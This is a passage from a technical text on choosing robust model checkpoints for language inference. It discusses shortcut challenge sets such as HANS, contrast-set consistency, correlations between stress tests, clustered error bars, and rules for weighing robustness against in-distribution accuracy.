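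*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a milder form of the same trade-off. Its version of focal loss raised average accuracy across the three HANS shortcuts from 25% to 49% on non-entailments and lowered it from 98% to 90% on entailments. That trade-off looks worthwhile, but a developer needs both figures to judge it.

### Contrast sets

A developer can also test both sides of a shortcut on almost the same text. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to examples from existing test sets, usually changing the correct answer. For instance, a parser has to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but if the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, it belongs to "demanded".

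An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model's consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every member right:

$$\mathrm{Cons}(c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}}\ \prod_{x \in B} \mathbf{1}\left[f_c(x) = y(x)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the collection of contrast sets, $f_c(x)$ is checkpoint $c$'s answer to example $x$, and $y(x)$ is the correct answer. One mistake makes the product zero for the whole set.

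This score penalizes a reversed shortcut as much as the original one. In the two HANS pairs about the actor and the judge, the same hypothesis follows from one premise but not from the other. A checkpoint that uses only word overlap answers "entailment" to both, and one that has reversed the shortcut answers "non-entailment" to both. Each is right once, so each has 50% accuracy and zero consistency. Random guessing between the two labels would also give 50% accuracy, but 25% consistency.

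Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets by making small edits to test examples. They measured consistency as the share of sets in which a model got the original and every edited version right. BERT classified 93.8% of the original film reviews correctly and 84.2% of the edited ones, with a consistency of 77.8%. On yes/no questions about a passage, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, with a consistency of 59.0%. A parser's consistency was only 17.3%. Greater difficulty doesn't fully explain these drops, because on the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, their own scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

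Consistency depends partly on accuracy, which makes a single figure hard to read. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out the limits for contrast sets with two members. If $\alpha$ is the accuracy over all the examples and $\gamma$ is the consistency, then

$$\max(0,\ 2\alpha - 1) \le \gamma \le \alpha$$

At 75% accuracy, consistency can range (apart from rounding) from 50%, if every error falls in a different pair, to 75%, if both answers are wrong in every pair that contains an error. If correct answers fell at random, consistency would be about the square of accuracy, or 56%.

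The parser averaged about 55% on original and edited sentences, so its consistency would be about 31% if its correct answers were distributed at random. Its actual consistency was much lower, at 17.3%, as happens when a model often gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair. Gardner and colleagues gave the same explanation, that the parser has a fixed preference for each combination of words. A reading-comprehension model had nearly the same consistency, 17.6%, but with an accuracy of only about 40%, which makes its consistency slightly better than random.

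Johnson and Marasović turn this comparison into a score called relative consistency, which is the probability that an equally accurate model with randomly placed correct answers would be no more consistent. In one of their examples, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93%, while a model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has a relative consistency of 37%. They note that the second model is still the better one to use. Plain consistency is therefore the better measure for choosing a checkpoint, and relative consistency helps diagnose why consistency is low.

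Contrast sets also catch the excessive invariance that adversarial accuracy can reward, because a checkpoint that gives the same answer after a small edit changes the correct one gets one of the two answers wrong. Since Gardner and colleagues wrote them without a model in the loop, they don't favour checkpoints that merely make different mistakes from an older model. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours, though experts still have to decide what to edit. Gardner and colleagues stress that a high score can't confirm that a model is right near the original examples, although a low score shows that it is wrong there.

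### More than one kind of failure

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how strongly robustness to one kind of failure correlates with robustness to another. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. For language inference, they pre-trained BERT-large five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each model on MNLI 20 times.

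The 100 resulting models all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on matched MNLI. D'Amour and colleagues then ranked them by accuracy on HANS and on the stress tests and calculated rank correlations. The table uses the matched version of each stress test where one exists.

| Test | Rank correlation with MNLI | Rank correlation with HANS |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 0.07 | |
| Antonyms | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| Length mismatch | 0.33 | 0.0 |
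| Negation | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Spelling errors | 0.40 | -0.1 |
| Word overlap | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.18 | 0.0 |

With 100 models, a correlation below about 0.2 is hard to distinguish from zero, so HANS scores are almost no help in predicting scores on the other tests, including the stress test for word overlap. Some stress tests are related to each other. Negation and word overlap, for example, correlate at 0.4 to 0.5, perhaps because both tests add a meaningless phrase to the sentence. Most other pairs are nearly unrelated.

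If scores on each test are roughly normal, the best of 100 models on one test will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that test. On a second test that has a correlation of $\rho$ with the first, the same model is expected to be only $2.5\rho$ standard deviations above average. A developer who picks the top model on HANS would therefore gain about half a standard deviation on word overlap and nothing on numerical reasoning.

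Selecting checkpoints on the average of several tests spreads the gain across them. If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.1, selecting on one of them gains 2.5 standard deviations on that test and 0.25 on each of the others. Selecting on the average of the four gains about 1.4 on each.

These correlations come from finished models, not from checkpoints of one run, although Zhou and colleagues found similarly weak links during training. They also mix variation from pre-training with variation from fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues' variance ratios imply that the pre-training seed accounts for more than half of the variance on spelling errors and about a sixth on HANS. A developer who starts from a single pre-trained model can't exploit that part of the variance by choosing among its fine-tuned checkpoints.

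#### The other end of the same shortcut

A single shortcut can cause failures that the challenge set designed for it doesn't test. Rajaee and colleagues sorted SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. When all the words overlapped, BERT got 99.7% of entailments but only 13.3% of non-entailments right, the same pattern seen on HANS. When the overlap was above zero but below 20%, it got 55.5% of entailments and 96.7% of non-entailments right. BERT had learned to associate low overlap with non-entailment as well as high overlap with entailment.

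HANS can't detect this, because every HANS pair has complete overlap. The debiasing methods in Rajaee and colleagues' comparison did little or nothing for the low-overlap entailments. A developer who wants to select against reliance on word overlap needs counterexamples with both high and low overlap.

#### Shortcuts that compensate for each other

A checkpoint can also get worse on some examples because it has stopped using a shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this in a simplified linear model, where evidence from the task itself and from each shortcut is added up and the sign of the total determines the answer.

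Suppose the task evidence has a strength of 2, word overlap 3 and negation 2. In a non-entailment pair with complete overlap and a negation word, overlap favors the wrong answer and negation the right one, so the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 and the model answers correctly. If a later checkpoint no longer uses negation, the total falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the answer is wrong. When the pair has no negation word, both shortcuts favor "entailment", and the same change only raises the total from 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 to −1. The model still gets those pairs wrong, so accuracy on the weakest group stays at zero.

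Alavi proves that, in this model, worst-group accuracy over all combinations of shortcuts never falls as training removes more of them, though accuracy on individual groups can fall. Experiments with image classifiers showed the predicted pattern. But in simulations where half of the training data had the shortcut removed, only 35% of the predicted declines occurred. A developer can catch such declines by checking each group's accuracy as well as the worst-group accuracy.

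No list of tests is complete. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that passing tests for known shortcuts doesn't show that a model uses features relevant to the task. The model may rely on a shortcut that nobody has tested for.

### Independent examples

A selection set needs enough examples of each kind, since the standard error for a small group can be larger than the differences between checkpoints. The examples also need to differ enough from one another. Accuracy on the 30,000 pairs in HANS varies across seeds about as much as it would on 130 unrelated pairs.

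*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions. If the scores within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one observation. For clusters of equal size, a standard approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the number in each cluster, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two examples in the same cluster. With 30 templates, 1,000 examples of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 examples are worth about 60 independent ones. Ten examples of each template would be worth about 55. Writing more sentences for the same templates is therefore almost useless if the aim is to learn how a checkpoint handles other constructions. The developer needs more templates.

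The usual standard-error formulas can also fail on small sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using them with fewer than a few hundred examples. For instance, if a checkpoint gets all 20 counterexamples right, its estimated standard error is zero, even though a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

### What a robust checkpoint can lose

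A robustness criterion should include in-distribution accuracy because improving robustness often lowers it. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), training BERT together with a model of the word-overlap shortcut raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9% but lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 83.0%. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often users will send inputs like those in HANS.

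The developer has to measure in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on the same checkpoint. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* found that researchers commonly retrained their visual question answering models on a more balanced dataset before measuring in-distribution accuracy. With the stronger of the paper's two penalties, accuracy on held-out training data was 10.5 points lower than the ordinary model's, but the difference was only 2.7 points after retraining on the balanced data. The usual practice would therefore have hidden most of this loss in accuracy.

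Another possible loss is precision, the share of examples given a label that really have it. Worst-group accuracy measures the share of a group's examples that the model labels correctly, which is a form of recall, so it doesn't capture this loss. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation across models between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, which is a model's lowest precision.

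The two CivilComments checkpoints that illustrated worst-class selection show this trade-off. The first classified 55% of toxic comments and 95% of the others correctly, while the second classified 75% and 88% correctly. Out of 1,000 comments, 175 of them toxic, the first flags about 96 toxic comments and 41 harmless ones, a precision of 70%. The second, which worst-class selection would choose, flags about 131 toxic comments and 99 harmless ones, a precision of 57%. The lower of the two class accuracies rises by 20 points, but the number of harmless comments flagged as toxic more than doubles. Yang and colleagues worry most about such trade-offs in medical diagnosis, where a false alarm can also do harm.

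### Combining the measures

A developer who measures all this has several numbers for each checkpoint and must choose one checkpoint. Averaging the numbers lets a gain on one measure make up for a loss on another, while scoring each checkpoint by its lowest number does not. Either rule can also require a minimum in-distribution accuracy.

These rules can disagree. Here are four invented checkpoints, with accuracies in percent:

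| Checkpoint | In-distribution | Counterexamples | Adversarial | Lower of the last two | Mean of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.6 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 47.5 |
| B | 84.5 | 58 | 52 | 52 | 55.0 |
| C | 84.3 | 64 | 49 | 49 | 56.5 |
| D | 83.2 | 70 | 51 | 51 | 60.5 |

Each of the four checkpoints is the best choice under a rule that somebody could reasonably defend. Checkpoint A has the highest in-distribution accuracy. If the developer instead requires in-distribution accuracy of at least 84.1%, half a point below the best score, this rules out D. Of the remaining three, B has the highest minimum of the other two accuracies, and C has the highest mean. Without that requirement, D has the highest mean.

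The mean weights the two robustness measures equally, but counterexample accuracy has more effect on the ranking because it varies by 25 points across the four checkpoints, while adversarial accuracy varies by only 3. The mean therefore ranks the checkpoints exactly as counterexample accuracy alone would. C scores 6 points higher than B on counterexample accuracy and 3 points lower on adversarial accuracy, so a weighted mean favors C if counterexamples get more than a third of the weight.

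The problem with the minimum is that it compares accuracies that aren't on the same scale, since adversarial accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. If a weaker attack had raised all four adversarial scores by 20 points, every checkpoint's lowest score would be its counterexample accuracy, and choosing by the minimum would select C with the floor and D without it. One way to avoid this is to measure each checkpoint's gains over A, the checkpoint the usual rule would keep. On counterexample and adversarial accuracy respectively, B gains 13 and 2 points, C gains 19 and loses 1, and D gains 25 and 1. B has the largest minimum gain, and adding the same number of points to every adversarial score wouldn't change that.

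B's lead over D on the minimum is also tiny. If the developer attacked 1,000 examples, each adversarial score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52% and 51% are effectively tied. The developer should decide in advance how to break ties, perhaps by preferring the checkpoint with the higher in-distribution accuracy.

The floor matters most for D, which beats C on both robustness measures and loses 1.1 points on ordinary data. Leaving attacks aside, suppose a share $s$ of the inputs in use are counterexamples, and treat in-distribution accuracy as accuracy on the rest. D gets more answers right than C if

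$$6s > 1.1\,(1-s)$$

or when $s$ is above about 15%. By the same calculation, C overtakes B at about 3%, and B overtakes A at 0.8%. A developer who expects 5% counterexamples has a reason to exclude D, and one who expects 30% has a reason to keep it.

This calculation counts every error equally, which may be wrong. For a system that removes comments, deleting harmless remarks about a minority group may be worse than missing some insults. The developer might then require a minimum accuracy on harmless comments that mention the group, and maximise another measure among the checkpoints that meet it. Experiments can't settle that choice, because it is a judgement about which failures matter.

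The developer should write down the selection rule (the measures, the attack and its limits, the weights, the floor and the tie-break) before scoring any checkpoint. Otherwise, they could pick a favourite from the results and then find a rule that selects it. If the results reveal a real flaw in the rule, the developer can still change it, but should report the change and run the final test on data that wasn't used for either version.
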